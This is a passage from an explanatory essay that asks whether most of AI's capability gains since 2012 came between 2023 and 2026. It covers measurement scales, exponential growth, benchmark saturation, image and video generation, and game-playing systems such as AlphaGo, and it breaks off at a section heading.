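# Growth in AI capabilities since 2012, and how much of it came in the last three years

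## The question and how progress can be counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as recognising objects, holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Its present era began in autumn 2012, when a program from the University of Toronto won a photograph-labelling contest by a wide margin.

The contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each entry had to identify the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, and the rules allowed five guesses per photograph (ImageNet, 2012). The Toronto team (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton) missed the right label on 15.3% of photographs. The runner-up missed it on 26.2%, according to ImageNet's table of results, and the next two teams were within a percentage point of the runner-up.

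The winning program, later known as AlexNet, was a neural network, a large web of simple units that each multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add them up and pass on a result. Training sets the weights. A procedure runs labelled examples through the network, compares each answer with the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The contest supplied 1.2 million photographs for training. The finished network, with its weights fixed, is called a model. AlexNet had 650,000 units and 60 million weights (also called parameters), and its training took about a week on two graphics processors. The runner-up relied on image features that people had designed.

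By December 2023 the leading AI systems were language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Google's paper *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company's new model, Gemini Ultra, solved 53.2% of MATH, a set of mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 52.9%. On easier, grade-school word problems, the two models scored 94.4% and 92.0%.

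On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof after running it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

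These examples all concern capability, which is what an AI system can do when given a task, rather than how widely people use it. They also concern the frontier, the best performance of any AI system available at a given date. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks such as ImageNet and MATH, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Riemann hypothesis is a single problem that nobody had solved.

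Many people who compare the three dates conclude that most of the progress is recent. The three-year claim is a testable version of that impression: more than half of AI's capability gain since 2012 came between December 2023 and December 2026. Entries to the 2012 contest closed on 30 September of that year, 14.2 years before December 2026, so the three-year window covers about 21% of the period. If progress had been perfectly steady, 21% of the gain would have come in that window, and the claim requires well over twice that share.

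### Share, pace and thresholds

People who say that most of the progress is recent can mean at least three things. They may mean that the last three years account for the larger share of the total gain, which is the literal claim. They may mean that the pace of improvement has increased. Or they may be counting thresholds, the notable things that AI could not do before and now can.

AI capabilities can grow faster in the last three years and still have made most of their gains before then. Suppose capability rose by one unit a year until December 2023 and by two units a year afterwards. The last three years would then account for 6 of the 17.2 units gained, or 35%. To reach half, the yearly gain in those years would have to be about 3.7 times the earlier average, because the earlier period is about 3.7 times as long.

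Whether a majority share of the gain implies a faster pace depends on what "pace" means. If it means units gained per year, a majority share does imply a faster average pace, by the same arithmetic. But researchers often describe AI's pace by a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double under steady exponential growth. Something that doubles every year gains more in its last three years than in all the years before them, although its doubling time never changes. A large recent gain is therefore not evidence that the doubling time has shortened.

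Counting the thresholds crossed in a period can mislead about both how much of the total rise happened then and whether progress sped up, as heating a pan of water shows. If the temperature rises at a constant rate from 20°C to 101°C, most of the visible change comes at the end, when the water boils, although the heating hasn't sped up and the last few degrees are a small part of the rise. If the water instead heats slowly from 20°C to 40°C and then quickly to 90°C, the second stage is faster and contains most of the rise, but the water never boils. A count of AI's "firsts" in 2024–2026 has the same weakness, since it depends on where people happened to place the milestones.

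### What kind of scale capability has

Any statement about the share of progress made in a given period assumes that gains from different years, such as 2014 and 2025, can be added together. Whether they can depends on the scale used to measure them. The standard terms for types of scale come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales in the 1940s by which operations are meaningful on their numbers.

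An ordinal scale gives only order. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the example of survey answers, where "strongly agree" is more than "agree" but nobody knows whether the step between them equals the step from "agree" to "neutral". On an interval scale, equal differences in the number always mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C equals a rise from 20°C to 30°C, though 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Calculating what share of the growth came in the last three years requires at least an interval scale. Stevens's table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals.

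In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argued that AI capability has no known interval scale, so nobody can say how big an advance was or whether progress is exponential. He reasoned that a test score has to be related first to the skill the test samples, such as answering mathematics questions, and then to the broader ability people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both steps can be inexact and still support a ranking, since a system that outscores another is probably better. Measuring how much better it is requires both steps to be close to exact, and for AI they are not.

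Even a measurement with a good unit can fail at the second step. Sprint times measure speed on a true ratio scale, and speed helps a footballer, but no one would use sprint times to measure the gap between two footballers. Lewis adds that a point can be worth more on one part of a scale than on another. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability. For a system that attempts scientific breakthroughs, a success rate of a few percent could already be transformative, and any further gain would be a bonus.

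Lewis gives the example of two people who score 6/10 and 4/10 on a mathematics test. It would be absurd to call the first 50% better at mathematics. The difficulty gets worse when we ask what share of the total progress came in a given period. Suppose a pupil masters the easy material in her first year, the medium material in her second and the hard material in her third, and takes one of two exams at the end of each year.

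| | Exam A: 60 easy, 20 medium, 20 hard questions | Exam B: 20 easy, 20 medium, 60 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark after year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Mark after year 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Mark after year 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the total gain in year 3 | 20% | 60% |

Both exams rank her three years correctly, but only exam B shows most of her progress in the final year. The exams differ only in how many questions of each kind the examiner chose to write, and no fact about the pupil determines which mix is right.

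The same gain in an AI benchmark score can reflect different amounts of progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a large improvement in mathematical ability or one new trick that happens to work on 60 similar problems.

Fabricio Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares the gaps between six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with the gaps between the same systems on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. From the first test to the second, the gaps grew by about a third in percentage points, nearly doubled in logarithms of the scores, and stayed about the same in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). The exact figures deserve little weight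 because six systems are few and the two tests differ in content, but the result depends heavily on the scale used. Scores also depend on how the test is run. Gemini Ultra's 94.4% on grade-school problems came from a majority vote over 32 attempts at each question, while GPT-4's 92.0% came from a different method, so even the small gap between them is partly due to how Google ran the test.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's scale types to guide the design of statistical software, arguing that this ignores decades of work in data analysis. That seems a fair complaint about rules for analysts, but it doesn't justify the three-year claim, because anyone who computes a share of progress still assumes that the steps are equal.

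If Lewis is right, many claims about progress still hold. Systems can still be ranked by capability. GPT-4 was more capable than its predecessors, and the best systems of late 2026 are more capable than GPT-4. The gaps between systems can also be roughly ranked when they are very unequal. Lewis compares this to democracy, where most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland, even though they couldn't put a number on either distance. Time lags are still meaningful too, as Lizka points out. If one developer's model matches in June what a rival's model scored the previous June, the lag is a year on any scale that keeps the order. Lewis's argument also leaves intact facts about what a system did on a given date, and quantities with their own units, such as money. Lewis thinks money is the least bad summary of AI's progress because people care about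 it directly.

Lewis's argument barely affects thresholds, since crossing one requires only that levels of capability can be ranked. It is a bigger problem for the share reading, which has a definite answer on any named measure but has one for capability in general only if every reasonable measure agrees. Lewis leaves open that this could change. Early thermometers also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand unevenly and differently, and physicists reached a proper temperature scale only by improving theory and instruments together over a long time. AI has no comparable theory yet, and its capability may not be a single thing that can be measured. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would still struggle to plan a wedding.

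### What steady exponential growth does to the answer

Many of the quantities that people cite for AI, from computing power to revenue, have grown roughly exponentially for long stretches. For any such quantity the share of the last three years follows from the doubling time alone. Let the quantity at time $t$ (in months) be

$$Q(t) = Q_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months. The part of today's level that arrived in the last 36 months is today's level minus the level 36 months ago, divided by today's level:

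$$\frac{Q(t) - Q(t-36)}{Q(t)} = 1 - 2^{-36/d}$$

The share does not depend on the time $t$. With a doubling time of seven months, it is 97% whether one calculates it in 2019, in 2026 or at any other date while the growth lasts. Lewis makes the point more sharply, noting that if something doubles every six months, the last seven months have always added more than all of history before them.

| Doubling time | Share of the total from the last 36 months | Share on a logarithmic scale since 2012 |
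|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 97% | 21% |
| 12 months | 88% | 21% |
| 24 months | 65% | 21% |
| 36 months | 50% | 21% |
| 48 months | 41% | 21% |

The right-hand column never moves, because on a logarithmic scale each doubling counts as one equal step. Steady growth takes the same number of steps every year, so the window gets exactly its 21%. (The middle column counts from zero. Counting from the level of September 2012 instead raises the slower cases a little and moves the break-even point from 36 months to between 38 and 39.)

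The same data can therefore support both "97% of the progress came in the last three years" and "21% of it did", depending on the scale. The plain scale has an obvious meaning for money, since two dollars buy twice as much as one, but nobody knows which scale better measures capability, or whether either measures it well. Even where the plain scale is the right one, the 97% figure doesn't show that 2023–2026 was unusual, because on the same curve the three-year claim would have been just as true in 2019 of 2016–2019. Showing that the recent period was unusual requires evidence that the doubling time became shorter.

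### When someone wrote the test

A benchmark's creation date also biases its measure of progress. People write new tests because current models pass the old ones, and they choose questions that current models fail. If a test written in December 2023 contained only problems beyond every model of the time, the best score at that date would be zero. AlexNet, which can only label photographs, and GPT-4 would both score zero, so the test would show none of the progress between them. Any progress it recorded later would fall inside the window, making the window's share 100%.

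Older tests err in the other direction, by understating recent gains. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them or register further improvement. On the grade-school problems, the top score was already 94.4% in December 2023. If a 2012 system would have scored zero, at most 5.6 of the 100 points were left to gain over the next three years, so this benchmark could not support the three-year claim however much systems improved. MATH could not support it either, because the top score was already 53.2%, and even a perfect score in 2026 would put less than half of the total gain in those three years.

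Benchmarks usually last one to three years before they saturate, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a harder test replaces each saturated one, and their scores are not comparable, so no single test yields a long trend line. Most of the tests that still separate the best models in December 2026 are therefore only a few years old, and charts built from them tend to favour the three-year claim. Lizka also suspects that, because developers want tests that can tell similar models apart, test-writers may concentrate their questions around the level of current models, which would stretch that part of the scale.

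One remedy is to combine many overlapping tests into a single scale, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Another is to grade tasks by how long they take a person, as the evaluation group METR does with its time horizon measure. Lewis doubts that either method gives a true interval scale. The cleanest evidence would come from a single test, written well before December 2023, that was easy enough to measure the early systems and hard enough that the latest ones have not reached the maximum score. If benchmarks last one to three years, very few such tests can exist.

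## Images and video: from classification to generation

The ImageNet contest used the same 1,000 categories every year from 2012 to 2017, so its results give an unusually clean record of early progress. That record begins with AlexNet, a convolutional network.

### Labelling photographs

Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). AlexNet's first layer has 96 small filters, each an 11-by-11-pixel patch of weights. The network slides each filter across the photograph, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. A high total means this part of the photograph resembles the filter's pattern, which after training is usually an edge at some angle or a blob of colour. The layer's output is a set of maps showing where each pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own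 filters over those maps, so it responds to combinations of edges, and deeper layers respond to larger combinations, such as wheels or faces.

The network applies each filter across the whole photograph, so it needs far fewer weights. The 96 filters have about 35,000 weights in total, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph would need about 150,000. A filter that learns a pattern in one part of the photograph can also detect it elsewhere. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al.) describes a network with five convolutional layers. Max-pooling follows some of these layers and keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last layers connect each unit to every unit in the previous layer and produce a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

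Banks were already using convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s. By 2012, more labelled photographs and computing power were available to train them. Graphics processors can do the same multiplication at thousands of positions at once, and the Toronto team wrote an efficient program to exploit that. The network had far more weights than training photographs, so it could have memorised the photographs. To prevent this, the team switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular other units.

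The result was an error rate of 15.3%, against the runner-up's 26.2%. Later winners mostly used deeper networks, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made the networks worse, even on the photographs they were trained on. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft solved this with ResNet, which had up to 152 layers. Each block of layers in ResNet takes an input $x$, computes a correction $F(x)$ and passes on $x + F(x)$. A block with nothing useful to add can leave its input almost unchanged, and the training signal can travel back through the additions without fading. ResNet's error rate was 3.6%. According to *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), this was probably close to the limit, because many of the remaining mistakes were on photographs with odd labels.

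People often compare that number with a human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from a single person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that untrained people often missed the right answer because they didn't know the category existed. The contest's organisers therefore relied on annotators who had studied the categories, and showed them 13 example photographs beside each category name. One annotator had an error rate of 5.1% and another had 12.0%. On 204 photographs that both labelled, the organisers put the error rate of an "optimistic" human, who errs only where both annotators did, at 2.4%. So ResNet had a lower error rate than either annotator, but perhaps not a lower one than the two combined.

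*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published error rate below the human rate of 5.1%, ten months before ResNet. The researchers warned that this didn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Much of the human error came from fine distinctions, such as between the contest's 120 kinds of dog, and from forgetting which categories were on the list.

By 2017, image classifiers had little room left to improve on ImageNet. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), researchers showed crowd workers the photographs that a network had got wrong, along with its answers, and asked whether any of the answers fitted. When the answers that workers accepted were counted as correct, the error rate of one version of ResNet fell from 6.4% to between 1.4% and 1.9%, depending on which mistakes the workers reviewed. The researchers described ImageNet as almost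 solved in terms of accuracy, and thought this explained why progress on it had slowed markedly.

SENet won the last contest, in 2017, with an error rate of 2.3%. The winning error rate had fallen by 13 points in the five years after AlexNet, leaving at most 2.3 points to gain in the years since. At least 85% of the improvement since AlexNet therefore came before 2018, so the three-year claim is false on this test, however good the systems of 2026 are.

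Measuring progress by halvings of the error rate instead of percentage points would in principle leave room for later gains, but ImageNet's labels are too unreliable to show them. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-labelled the photographs that researchers use to compare models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. With the corrected labels, the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet rose by 1.2% at most, while that of language models that accept images rose by 5–6%. A likely reason is that the ImageNet-trained models had partly learned the patterns in the original labels, including the mistakes.

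### How a network makes a picture

Image generation differs from classification in that many different pictures correctly match a description such as "a dog", whereas a photograph of a dog has one correct category. A network trained only to minimise its average error over all those pictures would produce a blur, and image-generation methods are largely ways to avoid this.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups, so blurry images get low probabilities because real photographs are sharp. Training also adjusts the generator, by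 passing the error signal back through the discriminator, so that its images get higher probabilities.

The first images were small and crude. By the end of 2018, Nvidia's StyleGAN could produce faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that were easy to mistake for photographs. But adversarial training was unstable and stalled if either network became much better than the other. A generator could also end up repeating a few convincing images instead of covering the variety in its training data. The method worked best on one type of subject at a time, such as faces.

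Diffusion replaced the contest between networks with a simpler exercise, which is removing noise. Researchers proposed it in 2015, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley made it work well in 2020. In training, the procedure takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so $x_t$ ranges from an almost clean picture to pure static. The network takes the noisy image and the step number as input and predicts the noise. Because the training procedure added the noise $\varepsilon$ itself, it can compare the prediction with $\varepsilon$ and adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference.

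To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts a little of that noise and repeats, typically for tens or hundreds of steps. The early steps set the broad layout and the later ones fill in detail. Starting from different static gives a different picture. Diffusion is easier to train than an adversarial pair largely because no single step has to produce an image from nothing.

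Text enters through captions. During training the network also receives a numerical encoding of each image's caption, which the procedure sometimes leaves blank. When generating, the program gets two noise predictions at each step, $\varepsilon_{\text{text}}$ with the user's description and $\varepsilon_{\text{blank}}$ without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{blank}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{text}} - \varepsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

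With the guidance strength $w$ above 1, the picture moves further towards what the description adds, at the price of less variety.

OpenAI's first DALL-E, in January 2021, showed that a network could draw from a written description. It built images piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. DALL-E 2 switched to diffusion in April 2022. Stable Diffusion followed in August of that year and needed much less computation. A separate network compresses a 512-by-512 image into about a fiftieth as many numbers, diffusion runs on the compressed version, and a decoder restores the full picture. Stable Diffusion's weights were free to download, and the model ran on a home computer with a good graphics card.

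### From pictures to video

A network that generates video has to work on all the frames together. A description such as "a woman walks down a street" fits countless women and streets, so frames generated separately would each show a different woman and street.

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on its video model Sora, describes the design that has since become standard. An encoder compresses the video, and the program cuts the result into space-time patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. All the patches start as noise. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then removes the noise from all of them together, using information from any patch to clean up any other. The patches for a woman's coat in the last second can therefore draw on those from the first. Because an image is a video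 with one frame, the same network can train on images and on clips of any length and shape.

Keeping a scene consistent throughout a video is still hard, partly because video contains so much data. Ten seconds at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels contain 221 million pixels. Doubling the length doubles the number of patches and, in a plain transformer, quadruples the number of pairs of patches to compare. Objects also have to stay consistent while they are out of view. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes a Sora demonstration of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee, in which the rim of the cup left the picture as the camera moved and later rose out of the waves.

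Motion adds another problem, because early mistakes carry forward. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) gave eight video models the first frame of a simulated scene and a short description of what would happen, such as an object falling or two objects rolling down ramps and colliding. It then compared the objects' paths in the generated videos with those in the simulation. Every model did worst on free fall, although that task has only one moving object. An error at the start of a long fall shifts every later position, whereas a botched collision is over quickly. Even the best model's typical position error was about twice the distance the objects should have moved. Some of that error may come from estimating depth from flat video, and the measure also penalises plausible motion that differs from the simulation.

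Jain and Wu also examined the internal values of one of the models, Alibaba's Wan 2.2. They could easily read off where an object was, but only weakly how fast it was moving or turning. A network that represents positions much better than speeds could well produce convincing frames but poor motion. When they trained the model further on 5,000 simulated clips, its path errors fell by about a fifth, and the look of the video hardly changed.

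### Four seconds to thirty

In October 2022, Google's Imagen Video could generate about five seconds of silent footage. The best-remembered clip of that era, from early 2023, shows a grotesque Will Smith eating spaghetti while his face and the food keep changing shape. Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators* still measures the field's progress from that clip. In November 2023, Stable Video Diffusion could generate up to 25 frames at a time.

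OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute. It said earlier systems often handled only shorter videos, videos of a fixed size or a narrow range of subjects. But OpenAI chose the clips it showed, and the version it released to the public that December limited videos to 20 seconds.

Google's Veo 3 added sound in May 2025. *Break the silence with Veo 3* advertises eight-second videos in which one model generates the picture, speech, sound effects and music. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* reports that people preferred Veo 3 to other leading models in Google's side-by-side comparisons, both overall and for how well it followed the description.

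Clip lengths grew again in 2026. Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reached 15 seconds early in the year (The Decoder, *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step*). ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generated several shots and the cuts between them in one pass, which, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, helps keep characters and scenes consistent. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, makes clips of up to 30 seconds that users can extend several times (Kobsik, 2026, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*). By November 2026, clips of 15 to 30 seconds with sound were standard, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

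Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 generates up to 20 seconds of full HD video, with dialogue in more than 14 languages, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*. Kling 4.0 has stereo sound and matches lip movements to speech in several languages, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026). It also produces 4K video, which has four times as many pixels as full HD, according to TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*.

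| Date | System | Longest single clip | Resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Imagen Video | 5 seconds | 1,280 × 768 | No |
| November 2023 | Stable Video Diffusion | 4 seconds | 1,024 × 576 | No |
| February 2024 | Sora (demonstration) | 60 seconds | up to 1,920 × 1,080 | No |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | 8 seconds | up to 1,920 × 1,080 | Yes |
| July 2026 | FLUX 3 | 20 seconds | up to 1,920 × 1,080 | Yes |
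| October 2026 | Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds | 4K | Stereo |

Clip length alone is a poor measure of progress, since nothing in the table exceeds the length demonstrated in February 2024. It is also a poor guide to what people can make. Kobsik mentions that the film director Neill Blomkamp used Seedance 2.0 to make *Nightborne*, a 13-minute short in which every image came from AI. A film of that length takes many clips, which somebody has to choose and order, so it is evidence of what a skilled person can do with the model.

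Blind votes come closer to measuring quality. The testing company Artificial Analysis shows people two videos made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In June 2026, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,211 on the company's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 1,080, so voters would prefer Seedance about 68% of the time. By late October, the top seven models on *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a separate leaderboard for animating still images, were within 20 points of one another. The January 2026 version of Google's Veo 3.1 was 112 points behind the leader, MiniMax H3, and would lose to it about two times in three.

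That is a quick turnover for nine months, but the ratings can't show when the longer-term improvement happened. Each list sets one model at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it, so ratings from different lists can't be compared, and neither list includes a model from 2023. Voters also judge what they notice, so they may favor an attractive video even if its physics is absurd.

In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly for physical absurdity. They gave six video models the same 600 scene descriptions and used other vision models to recover the objects' positions, sizes and speeds from the clips. Where they could, they checked those numbers against physical laws. Seedance 2.5 scored highest both for following the description (92 out of 100) and for mechanics and conservation laws (30). Wan 2.1, an Alibaba model from early 2025, scored 65 and 25. Both models scored about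 55 on whether objects move smoothly and don't disappear.

If those scores are a fair guide, recent models have improved far more at depicting what users ask for than at following the laws of mechanics. The evidence is suggestive at best. Wan 2.1 was a free model and probably not the best of its time, and the researchers chose by hand the thresholds that convert measurements into scores, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that the model gets 30% of physics right. Other tests support the same conclusion, though. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes a test from Tsinghua University with about 400 scenes for models to continue sensibly, such as a row of dominoes about to fall. All 11 models did worst on logical problems, including those that made the most polished clips.

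### What models still fail to see

Language models that accept images can now answer questions about photographs, a much broader skill than choosing among 1,000 categories. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, covering skills such as counting, following instructions and seeing. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

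The Google team wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the team required a model to be right on every variant and every repeated try. Random errors would cause part of this drop, because a model with a 3% chance of error on each question gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Many failures were intermittent, so the top models usually had the ability but used it unreliably.

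Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. That makes sense if the error comes at the start, when the network turns the image into numbers, because further reasoning can't recover a detail, such as a wisp of steam, that is missing from those numbers.

The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and the 73% doesn't describe the mistakes models make in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the broader finding. It found consistent weaknesses in models using 2,876 questions on tasks from reading text to tracking objects, and it established separately that ordinary people could answer the questions reliably.

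### When the gains came

Almost all the measurable improvement on ImageNet came before 2018, but neural networks in 2017 could not have attempted the question about the mugs. Vision models therefore kept improving after ImageNet could no longer measure their progress.

Still-image generation improved substantially both before and after December 2023. Adversarial networks, diffusion and text guidance all came earlier, and anyone could already generate a convincing picture by typing a sentence. Midjourney v6, released that month, ranked first among more than a dozen image generators when Artificial Analysis began running blind votes, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* shows newer models from OpenAI and Google in the top places on another voting site by February 2026. The later models follow complicated instructions better, edit existing pictures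 and write legible text inside them. The two rankings have no common scale, so how much of the total improvement came after 2023 is a matter of judgement.

Video best supports the three-year claim. In November 2023, when the three-year period began, video models could produce a few seconds of silent, unstable footage. Every system in the table and text above with built-in speech or several connected shots came later. But the dates slightly overstate how much of the progress belongs to this period. OpenAI presented Sora less than three months into it, and Sora combined diffusion with transformers, both of which researchers had already developed for images.

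## Game-playing and other specialised systems

Progress in board games came much earlier than progress in video. Programs overtook the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins came in 2020. In fields like these, it is hard to defend the claim that most progress came in the last three years. Most of the game programs used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

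### Learning from the score

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google soon bought. The network's input is the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action, it outputs an estimate of the points the program will score from then on if it takes that action now.

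These estimates start out useless, and there are no labelled examples to correct them. The program corrects them against its own later experience instead. Suppose it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives $r$ points and reaches situation $s'$. A better estimate for the action is then

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $Q(s', a')$ is the network's estimate for action $a'$ in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. Training moves the old estimate towards this value. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, the point arrives well after the bat hits the ball. At first only the estimate for the last move before the point rises. The move before that now leads to a promising situation, so its estimate rises too, and over many repetitions the credit travels back to the hit.

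The program also had to try actions it didn't yet rate highly, so it chose at random every time at first and 10% of the time later. Because consecutive screens are nearly identical, the researchers stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay.

The 2013 program beat all earlier ones on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015 DeepMind had tried 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the program beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and scored more than 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. Games with rare rewards stayed difficult because random play almost never earns the first point. *Learning to Play*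 (2026) reports that a 2020 program overcame this difficulty and succeeded at all 57 games in the standard set, using a controller that adjusted its learning to each game.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. Chess programs had long worked by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, but researchers widely believed that nobody could write such a scoring rule for Go.

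*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of neural network in DeepMind's AlphaGo. One kind, the policy network, takes the board as if it were an image and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the player's actual move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy then played against older versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

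The value network predicts the winner from a board position. The first attempt to train it failed because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. The team fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

A tree search combines the networks. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

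$$Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore begins with moves that a good player might consider, and keeps returning to those that turn out well. When it reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and a fast, crude policy also plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update every move on the path. When the simulations end, it plays the move it has tried most often.

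The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a more varied set of moves.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, and in May 2017 an improved version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

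Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used no human games. It began with the rules and a network with random weights, and played against itself using tree search. The network estimated both how promising each move was and who would win. Because the search looked ahead, it chose better moves than the network did alone. Training therefore adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual results of the games. The improved network then made the next search stronger. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

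Much of the gain in Go came early. On DeepMind's rating scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 rated 3,144. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rated 5,185 two years later. For most of the gain since 2012 to have come in the last three years, Go programs would have had to gain more than 2,000 further points since December 2023. A program rated 2,000 points below its opponent would be expected to win about one game in 100,000, and there probably wasn't that much room to improve on the best programs of 2017.

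### Matches with special rules

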